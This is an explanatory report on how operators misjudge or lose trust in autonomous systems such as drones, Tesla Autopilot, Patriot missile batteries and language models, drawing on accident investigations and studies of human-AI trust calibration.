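# When Autonomous Systems Fail Through Misunderstanding or Attack: Lost Trust and Visible Limits

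## How do misunderstanding and attack differ from ordinary faults?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses some of its own actions based on what it senses or reads, without a human command at each step. Examples include driver-assistance systems, drones and AI software agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a database. The operator is the person who uses the system, supervises it or answers for what it does. An obvious cause of failure is a defect, such as a dead sensor or a bad line of code. But a system can also fail its operator with every part in working order, because the operator misjudged what it could do or because somebody tampered with it or with the data it receives.

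Suppose an operator sends a drone to photograph a cracked bearing under a bridge a kilometre away. The screen shows that the drone has arrived, but its pictures are close-ups of the wrong piece of steel. A software fault might explain this, such as an update that converts coordinates wrongly. Fog might also explain it, because the drone finds its way over the last few metres by camera and its makers built it for clear air. The operator could not see the bridge from the launch point and sent the drone anyway. Or someone might have fed the drone false position data.

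These flights can look the same to the operator, but they call for different responses. If the software is at fault, the operator should ground every drone running the same version until it is fixed, and better weather will not help. After the foggy flight, the drone needs no repair, but the operator needs to wait for clear air and learn where the drone's limit lies. If the position data was false, another flight may fail in the same way even with new software and clear weather. Other drones nearby may also be at risk, the logs are evidence, and last month's inspections may need to be checked again.

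Drone light shows, in which hundreds of small aircraft fly programmed paths a metre or two apart, offer rough real-life counterparts. According to the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, the crew of a December 2024 show in Orlando, Florida, launched the drones without having sent them the file that held their final flight paths. The show's position was also 7 degrees out of alignment, which brought the safety boundary too close to the audience. The drones rose unevenly and collided, and one of them seriously injured a child. This was a set-up mistake rather than a software bug, and the company's proposed remedies fit it: more time on site, more training, and a senior pilot on call to verify each step before launch.

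A 2023 drone show in Melbourne had similar trouble, with wind instead of fog. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated and published its findings in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025). The pilot knew that the drones had a wind limit of 15.6 knots, and had cut back a test flight the night before because the wind was above it. On the evening of the show, ground-level readings were between 12 and 14 knots. The pilot remarked that nobody had measured the gusts at show height, and then launched. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, the control screen showed 45 drones out of position. The swarm flew on automatically into wind of more than twice the limit, and 427 of the 500 drones ended up in the harbour. The control screen had displayed the wind speed acting on the drones throughout, but the pilot did not know this, and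 the software had no alarm to draw attention to the figure.

In Hong Kong in 2018, drones also lost their place and dropped into a harbour. Coconuts' *Police investigate after 40 drones plunge into Victoria Harbour during light show* reported that police were considering whether the cause was malfunction or sabotage. The show had worked on the previous two evenings. According to the South China Morning Post's *Drone display at Hong Kong Wine & Dine Festival cancelled*, the tourism board's director said that the police had ruled out hacking and concluded that someone had jammed the GPS signal. McCarthy, Zheng and Tsang's *HK$1 million in damage caused by GPS jamming* put the toll at 46 of 100 drones. Jamming blocks a signal rather than falsifying it, so the parallel with the bridge drone is loose, but the pilots were in the same position, with drones that had worked on Friday failing on Saturday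 although nothing about them had changed.

Sometimes the cause of a failure isn't established for months. When 89 drones came down at a Sydney show on 25 May 2026, the company that flew them blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment", as City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* reported. That description could fit either a stray transmitter or sabotage. ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it in the last quarter of the year.

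### What trust rests on

All of these failures can make an operator lose trust in a system. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the person's behaviour in letting the machine act. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behaviour, but workload, self-confidence and shortage of time also have an influence. An operator can therefore rely on a machine without trusting it much. The Melbourne pilot had doubts about the wind but launched the drones anyway, with a client asking for a decision and senior managers there to watch. The ATSB judged that the pilot was probably under pressure to go ahead, so the launch is poor evidence of how far the pilot trusted the drones that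 evening.

A person's trust in a machine is distinct from the machine's trustworthiness. *A Framework for Discussing Trust in Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2017), from the US research organisation MITRE, equates trustworthiness with a system's real competence, given the authority people have granted it and the possible consequences of its actions. That competence exists whether or not anyone can measure it, and it gets harder to measure as systems grow more complex. MITRE's rule is that trust should not exceed trustworthiness, and it offers aviation regulation as a model. Regulators let twin-engine airliners fly further from a diversion airport as confidence in their engines grows.

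Lee and See ask for more than MITRE's ceiling, because they call trust calibrated only when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. They add two refinements that matter for the bridge drone. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. An operator with poor resolution trusts a drone that succeeds half the time about as much as one that nearly always succeeds. Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system at the right moment. An operator might trust the drone's flying but doubt its camera, or trust the drone at noon but doubt it at dusk.

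Lee and See name three grounds on which people decide how far to trust a machine. Performance is what the machine does, including its record and reliability. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it exists and whether people are using it as its designers intended. For the bridge drone, performance is the number of good photographs so far, process is that it steers by camera at close range, and purpose is that its makers built it to inspect structures for its owners. People also reason from one ground to another, as when a long run of good photographs persuades an operator that the drone's method must be sound. Trust that rests on only one ground tends to be fragile.

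A misunderstanding is mainly an error about performance and process. The operator who flew into fog assumed that the drone would perform as well there as it had in clear air, and either did not know or did not consider that it needed good visibility. The error also concerns purpose in one sense, because the designers did not intend the drone to fly in fog, but the drone was still working for its operator, though badly.

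An attack is different, though applying Lee and See's definitions to attacks is an inference. A drone that receives false position data may be performing perfectly, flying exactly where the data directs it, by the same process as always. But the flight now serves someone else's goals. Lee and See point out that a machine has no intentions of its own and embodies those of its designers. Once someone else controls its inputs, the machine may be carrying out that person's intentions, and its good record is no reassurance because it dates from when the machine served its owner. Research on trust between people, which Lee and See review, found that trust based on understanding the other's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. If that holds for machines too, an attack undermines the less fragile kind of trust. Only experiments can show whether people's trust actually drops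 further after an attack than after a breakdown.

### Misuse, disuse and the operating domain

When people's trust in a system doesn't match its capability, harm comes from how they rely on it. Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for this in 1997. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that would have helped. Neither term implies bad intent, so "misuse" here does not refer to an attacker feeding a drone false data. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers.

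Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the events are that an alarm should detect. Suppose the bridge drone has an obstacle alarm, and a real obstacle appears on 10 flights in 10,000. The alarm catches all 10 but also goes off on 1 per cent of the other flights. That makes about 100 false alarms for 10 real ones, so only about one alarm in eleven is correct. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm will be right most of the time, but will eventually hit an obstacle.

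Their fourth term, after use, misuse and disuse, is abuse. It describes designers and managers automating a task without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with the result. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so not every misunderstanding should be attributed to the operator. In Melbourne, the company had no procedure for checking that its pilots knew all the relevant functions of the control software, and the manufacturer had displayed a safety-critical number on the screen without an alarm.

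The assumptions that misuse violates are often written down. Engineers call this written form the operational design domain, or operating domain for short. It describes the conditions for which the designers built a system or one of its features, such as certain roads, weather or tasks. It records what the designers intended, and it may not match the error boundary, the line between the cases a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong.

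For cars, the domain is paired with a scale of automation levels. The engineering standards body SAE International defines six in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), since revised, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The most important break for operators is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 (partial driving automation), the system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over, with or without a warning. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all of the driving while it is engaged, although at Level 3 only within a limited domain. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives a traffic-jam assistant meant only for freeway jams as an example of Level 2. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe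 features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. A driver can therefore make two separate mistakes. One is to use the traffic-jam assistant on a country road, which is outside its domain. The other is to read a phone while using it in a freeway jam, which is inside the domain but treats a Level 2 feature as if it were Level 3.

### Safety and security

Engineers usually divide harm prevention into safety, which concerns accidents, and security, which concerns malice. The faulty update and the fog are safety problems, and the false position data is a security problem, even if the drone hits the same painter in each case. MITRE lists design defects, unanticipated situations, faulty or missing data, and deliberate attacks together as things that increasingly autonomous systems must withstand.

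The distinction matters because past experience is less useful against an opponent. If fog has spoiled one flight in fifty over the past three winters, that rate is a fair guide to next winter, because fog does not respond to the operator's precautions. An attacker may well change tactics after a countermeasure, and can wait for the one inspection that matters. Ten thousand clean flights therefore show that a drone copes with ordinary conditions, but very little about how it would cope with someone who wants it to fail.

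Yet the symptoms alone may not reveal the cause of a failure. Atkinson (2015) makes the general point in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines* that the faults peculiar to intelligent machines may appear in normal operation or result from a purposeful attack. An operator who begins to wonder which it is has entered a state researchers call suspicion, in which people suspend judgement and consider malicious intent as one possibility.

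### When a fall in trust is a loss

Under Lee and See's definition, a drop in trust after a failure is damage that needs repair only if the lost trust was warranted. An operator who trusted the drone in fog was overtrusting it, and if the failed inspection lowers that trust to match what the drone can do in fog, the operator is better off than before.

In practice, trust rarely falls by exactly the right amount in exactly the right conditions. Treat trust, roughly, as the success rate an operator expects, and suppose that the drone gets the right picture on 95% of flights in clear air and 40% in fog. Before the failure, the operator expects 95% in any weather. Afterwards, the operator expects 60% in any weather. The operator's error has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 20 in fog, but grown from zero to 35 in clear air. If nine flights in ten are in clear air, the average error has risen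 from 5.5 points to 33.5. If the operator's trust had been specific to the weather, it would have fallen to 40% in fog and stayed at 95% in clear air. Too much trust in fog is also the more serious error, because it can wreck a drone or hurt someone, while too little on a clear day may mean only that a person has to climb up and take the photograph.

Attacks make it harder to judge how much trust a system should lose, because trustworthiness includes how well the system withstands interference. If anyone with the means could have fed the bridge drone false position data, then it was less trustworthy than its record suggested on every flight, including those nobody disturbed. Some of the trust it loses when the attack is discovered was therefore undeserved. Once engineers have fixed the vulnerability and verified the fix, an operator who still refuses to fly the drone on a clear day is giving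 up inspections it would have done well.

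## How do people come to misjudge what a machine can do?

An operator who sends a drone into fog is acting on a mental model of the drone. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) describes mental models as simplified pictures of the world that help people make sense of what they learn and predict what will happen next. A mental model of a machine covers what it does, how it works and when it fails. People build this model from the machine's appearance, its reputation, their early experience with it, and what they know of human ability, all of which carry some information but can also mislead.

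### Appearance and reputation

People can misjudge a machine when its appearance suggests an ability unrelated to how it looks. A drone the size of a dinner plate is clearly too small to lift a person, so appearance is sometimes a sound guide. But a designer can give a robot a face, or a chatbot a warm voice, without improving anything else about it. Research reviewed in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) found that people automatically expect human-like interfaces to be better than machine-like ones at tasks suited to human intelligence.

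The way a company describes a system can have a similar effect. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), participants answered questions about 40 mental capacities that large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, might have. Presenting the models as companions affected their answers.

An operator can learn from a machine's reputation things they could not find out alone, such as a fault that appears once in a thousand flights. But other people's reports come from different tasks and weather, and they may not describe the product well even under those conditions. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. If that is generally true, a reputation can sustain itself for a while, because people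 who expected a lot write good reviews, which raise the next user's expectations.

### What a clean record teaches

Personal experience with a machine can quickly outweigh what people saw or read about it beforehand. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people, mainly students or people with an academic background, to imagine a 28-day safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. Participants first watched a video of the robot preparing food either properly or badly, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. Each day of the safari, they chose between a jungle trip, with videos and interesting facts, and a dull drive to another village, where they could check on the feeding and call for help if it had failed. The cat could survive two and a half days without food. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed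 on three consecutive days in the fourth.

Average trust, on a scale from 0 to 10, was 5.0 before the safari, 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Over those three weeks, checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. By the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats had died, and average trust had dropped to 3.4. Under the rules of the scenario, checking every second day would have saved every cat, but it would have meant giving up half the jungle trips.

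The video made a large difference at first. People who had seen the robot succeed gave it 6.5 before the safari, and people who had seen it fail gave it 3.5. After one week of flawless feeding, the scores were 7.6 and 6.8. The reviews made a smaller initial difference (5.3 against 4.7), which soon disappeared. Neither the video nor the reviews had a statistically significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died, but this is weak evidence that they had no effect. The death rate was 64% after the good video and 52% after the bad one, and the study was too small to show whether that gap is real.

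It is also debatable whether these people overtrusted the robot. Some trust is reasonable after a feeder has worked for 21 days, and Ullrich and colleagues concede that one could call their design unfair. No real cat was at risk either. Still, 21 days without a fault is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because a feeder that failed at random on 13% of days would have about a one in twenty chance of achieving it.

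Outside the laboratory, the conditions in which a machine earned a good record matter as well as the record's length. Ullrich and colleagues describe a general pattern in which designers build and test a machine for ordinary conditions, and it usually succeeds because most days are ordinary. The operator comes to trust it more than its abilities justify and begins to use it in harder conditions, where it is more likely to fail. Some Tesla drivers did this when they took their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on. The researchers advise testing a technology at the expected limit of its capability. The operator of the bridge drone would learn more from a flight in light mist, somewhere a failure would do no harm, than from another success on a clear day.

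### Learning where a machine fails

To decide when to take over, an operator needs to know the machine's error boundary, which a success rate alone does not show. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) treats this boundary as a function that gives "true" for every case the machine gets right and "false" for every case it gets wrong. It treats the operator's mental model as a second function, which gives "true" wherever the operator trusts the machine. Where the two functions differ, the operator either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

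An invented example shows how much this can matter. Drones A and B each get the right picture of a bridge on 90% of flights. An inspector who climbs up with a camera gets it 95% of the time, whatever the weather. Nobody finds out until later whether a picture was right. Drone A fails whenever it rains, which happens on 10% of jobs, and never fails otherwise. If the inspector climbs in the rain and sends the drone the rest of the time, the team's success rate is:

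0.90 × 100% + 0.10 × 95% = 99.5%

Drone B fails at random. The inspector can't predict which flights will fail, so every flight has a 90% chance of success. Every climb has a 95% chance, so if only accuracy counts, the inspector should do every inspection by hand. That would still be the best policy if Drone B improved to a 94% success rate.

A wrong mental model can waste Drone A's advantage. Suppose the inspector notices some failures but blames them on wind, which is strong on 10% of jobs and unrelated to rain. Climbing on windy days and flying on the others gives 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 90% = 90.5%, which is worse than the 95% from always climbing.

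Bansal and colleagues studied what makes an error boundary learnable by hiring workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 25 for each version of a game set on an assembly line. For each object, an AI adviser called Marvin recommended whether to label it defective. The player could accept the recommendation or press a button to compute the right answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong, while pressing the button earned nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right, because at 80% the average gain (0.80 × 4 cents) equals the average loss (0.20 × 16 cents). The software chose at random what counted as defective, so players could not get better at the inspection itself and could improve only by learning when Marvin was likely to be wrong.

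On average, players did learn. In one worker's game, Marvin failed on small circles of any colour. The worker lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on small red circles. The worker then lost more money on small blue circles before learning to override Marvin on those too. After one more mistake on a small red circle, the worker seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant, and made few mistakes after about round 45. The worker's early idea of when Marvin failed was too narrow. A player could also make the opposite mistake and distrust Marvin on everything small.

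Players scored higher when Marvin's failures had a simple boundary, such as one combination of features (red squares) rather than two (red squares and small circles). Scores also generally fell as objects gained more visible features, which gave players more possible explanations to consider. But when Marvin failed on a single combination, making that combination more specific raised scores. There are fewer small red squares than red squares, for example, so Marvin made fewer errors.

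Random failures hurt players' choices most when Marvin could fail both inside and outside the problem group. In two versions, Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects in the problem group and never outside it. The share of players who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of the problem group and 15% of everything else, and the share stayed close to 50%. One possible reason is that accepting Marvin's advice outside the problem group earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 minus 0.15 × 16), so even the right policy brought frequent losses and little reward.

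These results probably overstate how well people learn. Bansal and colleagues discarded the worst-scoring quarter of workers to filter out spam, and may also have discarded honest players who never worked out the boundary. Players also found out immediately whether each decision was right. Someone who asks a software agent to summarise a contract may not discover for a year that the summary left out an important clause.

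Failures can look random to an operator even when they have a pattern. If a drone fails whenever its battery is cold, but the screen does not show the battery's temperature, the operator cannot learn the rule. Other systems, such as language models, produce partly random output by design, so a request that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests that designers ask how consistently a system responds to the same input, and how much a small change in the input alters the output.

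Larwood and colleagues also ask whether performance declines gracefully near the edge of the operating domain. A gradual decline can conflict with learnability because it creates a band of conditions in which the machine only sometimes works, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that people find such a band harder to learn than a clean edge. But a few mild failures in thin fog may warn the operator about thick fog.

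Knowing where a machine fails can help people prevent the failure as well as decide when to take over. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a combat game alongside AIs with planted faults. One fault made the AI stop attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. A player who understood this could keep the fault from appearing by using other units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. The paper suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make a better teammate than a more capable but complicated one.

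### When the machine changes

Users learn what a system can do over many interactions, as *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) points out. A software update can suddenly make what they have learned wrong. Suppose the makers of Drone A release a version that works in rain but fails when the sun is low, which happens on 5% of jobs, none of them rainy. The drone's own success rate rises from 90% to 95%. But the inspector does not know about the change, so still climbs in the rain and flies the drone in low sun.

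Rainy jobs make up 10% of the total, and the inspector succeeds on 95% of them, which adds 9.5 points to the team's success rate. The drone adds 85 points from the dry jobs without low sun and none from the other dry jobs. The team's success rate is therefore 94.5%, down from 99.5%, even though the drone has improved. If the inspector learned to climb in low sun instead of rain, the success rate would rise to 99.75%.

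Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, which is the share of the old version's successes that the new version also gets right. The old Drone A succeeded on 90 of every 100 jobs, and the new one succeeds on 85 of those 90, so the score is about 94%. If the update had instead fixed half of the failures in rain and added no new ones, the drone would also succeed 95% of the time, but its compatibility score would be 100%, and the inspector's old habits would still give 99.5%.

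In earlier work on updates, Bansal and colleagues showed that a more accurate but incompatible version can make the person and the machine perform worse together. They recommend training new versions to avoid new errors in cases where users have learned to trust the system. The score is cruder than this advice because it also counts cases that the operator never handed to the machine.

Some machines change their behaviour during a single job. An airliner's automation, for example, has many modes, and the same pilot input can have different effects depending on the mode. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that airline pilots could lose track of the active mode, partly because the automation sometimes changed modes without a new command from the crew. This is called mode confusion, and it can lead to a mode error, in which a person does what would be right in a different mode,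 or to an automation surprise, in which the machine does something its user did not expect.

A pilot can know exactly what every mode does and still be wrong about which one is on. The same could happen to the operator of a software agent. For example, an agent might draft changes to a customer database in one mode and carry them out in another. Its operator switches to the second mode for a small correction, forgets to switch back, and later asks the agent to clear out old records, expecting a draft to review. The agent deletes the records instead. The operator understood both modes, so more practice with either would not have prevented the mistake.

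### Expecting language models to fail as people do

A person's skill at one task is often a fair guide to their skill at another. Someone who can solve college physics problems, for example, can almost certainly do school arithmetic. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people apply this reasoning to language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logical reasoning.

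For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates. When they did, the changes followed patterns that a small language model, BERT, could learn to predict. Given one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT could identify which was which about 81% of the time. Its predictions suggested that wrong answers affect beliefs more often than right ones. A wrong answer to an easy question made people doubt that the model they were judging could handle hard questions, but a right answer did little to raise their confidence.

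This is reasonable when judging people, but language models have a different pattern of strengths. Llama-2 70B, one of the models Vafa and colleagues tested, correctly tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle and failed on another with almost the same wording. It also calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes a related problem called "potemkin understanding", in which a model does well on one test of a concept but badly on another that would be easy for a person who understood it. For example, a model might define metaphor correctly but be poor at recognising metaphors in a text.

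A more capable model can do worse in practice if people overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Someone who uses the weaker model only for arithmetic gets no wrong answers. But if they conclude that the stronger model can do all mathematics, and ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

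To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored how well the answers of eight models matched people's expectations. For each question, the score was:

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, b is the person's belief that it would be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers, which is higher when the stakes are higher. The score assumes that a user relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). When α is 1, that threshold is 50%, and GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence. But the gap at high stakes was small, and the beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing only one answer.

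The models in that study are now several generations old, and newer ones may well pass the tests that Llama-2 failed. Two experiments from 2026 depend less on the models of their time, because the researchers controlled the AI's errors. They examine how people learn from errors, but don't show whether the mismatch Vafa and colleagues found has narrowed in current models.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people a simulated assistant for three jobs. It was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each job, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round. They carried their beliefs about the assistant's accuracy over from one job to the next. Someone who ended a job with an estimate 10 points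 higher than another participant's typically began the next job with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational person would judge the assistant afresh on each unrelated task. That seems too strict, because participants could not know that the accuracies were unrelated, and a well-made assistant might be good at several things. But carrying trust from one task to the next is risky when the assistant does the first well and the second badly.

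Within each job, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right with probability m, and holds that belief as firmly as if it rested on n earlier results. After the next result, the belief should change by (result − m)/(n + 1), where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If m is 70% and n is 9, a wrong answer should lower the belief to 63%, but at half the rate it falls only to 66.5%. A mistaken first impression therefore lasts longer than the evidence warrants. This matters because participants decided whether to let the assistant answer based mainly on how accurate they believed it was.

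*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are especially put off by errors that a human would not make. In the experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones, but they had a significantly larger effect on how useful people said they expected AI to be.

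If the tool had kept the same success rate, a chance to use it would have been worth an average of 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five errors in ten. Bids fell by 6 cents while that value fell by 20. This looks like the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found, but bidders had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have allowed for their own mistakes.

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a machine whose errors differ from a human's if they can see the pattern clearly. Calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and useless at language, yet people rely on them without hesitation. The pattern may be harder to see in language models. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* reviews research that found people tend to decide that a model either can or cannot do something, without allowing that it might do it only sometimes.

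### Judging a single answer

Someone who knows how often a language model is right must still decide whether to believe a particular answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, a probability that researchers can calculate from the model's internal workings but users do not normally see. The 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

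Participants who read the models' standard explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants rated the right one higher about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information that did not reach the user.

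Longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at spotting its errors. Explanations worded to reflect the model's confidence reduced people's overconfidence and helped them spot errors. Their own answers did not become more accurate, because most of them did not know the subjects well enough to correct the model.

People may not overestimate the models by as much in everyday use. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50 to 63% of the time. People who expected the usual mix of questions would have rated the models too highly. The choice of questions does not explain why people had such difficulty telling right answers from wrong ones.

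Even if people could see exactly how confident a model was, they could still misjudge it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) points out that a model's confidence can match its average error rate without showing which particular answers are wrong. In one of its examples, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% would also discard more than half of the correct ones.

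Asking a model what it can do is not reliable either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that every model tested remained overconfident about its ability to complete tasks, even after repeated failures, although some, particularly Anthropic's Claude models, became much less overconfident. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites research finding that people do ask chatbots about their capabilities, and warns that programmers who overestimate an assistant may waste time trying to make it do something impossible.

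## What has happened when people relied on machines beyond their limits?

In the assembly-line game, misjudging the machine cost players only a few cents. Outside the laboratory, false beliefs about machines have contributed to deaths and the loss of business records. The best-known cases involve car drivers, missile crews, airline pilots and, more recently, people who gave tasks to software agents.

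In each case somebody misunderstood the machine, but that was not necessarily the main cause of the harm. The machine may have had a design defect, meaning that a reasonable change to it would have prevented the harm even if the operator had understood it no better. Or the operator may have been negligent, meaning that they knew the limit, or had a fair chance to learn it, and carried on anyway. One way to decide is to ask whether better information, a better machine or more care would have prevented the harm, though often more than one of them would have.

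### Tesla Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that slows for the vehicle in front with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla classes it as Level 2, so the driver must watch the road the whole time. *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing report from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, examines whether Autopilot weakened that supervision. It covers about two million cars.

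The investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. They excluded 489 because there was too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 included 13 fatal crashes, in which 14 people died.

In 211 of the 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet roads. Tesla's recommendations ruled out using Autopilot in those conditions, so these drivers had taken it outside its operating domain. In the other 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off Autosteer. This looks like the mode confusion that Sarter and Woods found in pilots, because a driver who doesn't notice the change may still rely on Autosteer to steer.

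NHTSA attributed these crashes to a mismatch in Autopilot's design. Autopilot had high control authority, meaning roughly that it did a lot of the driving itself, and it was easy to switch on, both of which encouraged drivers to trust it. But its controls against use outside the operating domain or without proper supervision were too weak to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA concluded that this mismatch created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

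The crash counts are stronger evidence about what drivers did than about what they believed. NHTSA inferred drivers' expectations from crash patterns, vehicle tests, comparisons with other makers' cars and published research. A driver can know that a Level 2 system needs watching and still stop watching because nothing has gone wrong for weeks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email by Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who tested Autopilot in the weeks before its first fatal US crash in 2016. McNeill got so comfortable that he drove past exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He admitted in the same sentence that this was not a recommended use, so more information would hardly have helped him.

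Kahn and colleagues report that in the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, and the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. When many drivers make the same mistake with the same product, its maker can foresee that others will too, even if each case looks like negligence on its own. Tesla largely accepted this in December 2023, when it recalled every model equipped with Autopilot to strengthen the warnings and acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent driver misuse. Misunderstanding is most plausible as an explanation for the 111 crashes that followed an accidental switch-off, while a design that tolerated inattention better explains many of the others.

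### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the software is more likely to misidentify what the radar detects. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army's guidance at first ruled it out. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic because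 ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception. The Army was impressed, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft.

By 2003, crews generally believed that the system's identifications were reliable. Their training encouraged this belief, but the test record gave it much less support. According to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), the Army's pre-war testing included a few interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of missions in the war, many with features the tests had not covered.

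Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Afterwards, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, but they left the software in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer supervising several batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready". The director meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires if it has a target, and one launcher fired an interceptor. The interceptor searched for the missile and found the F-18 instead.

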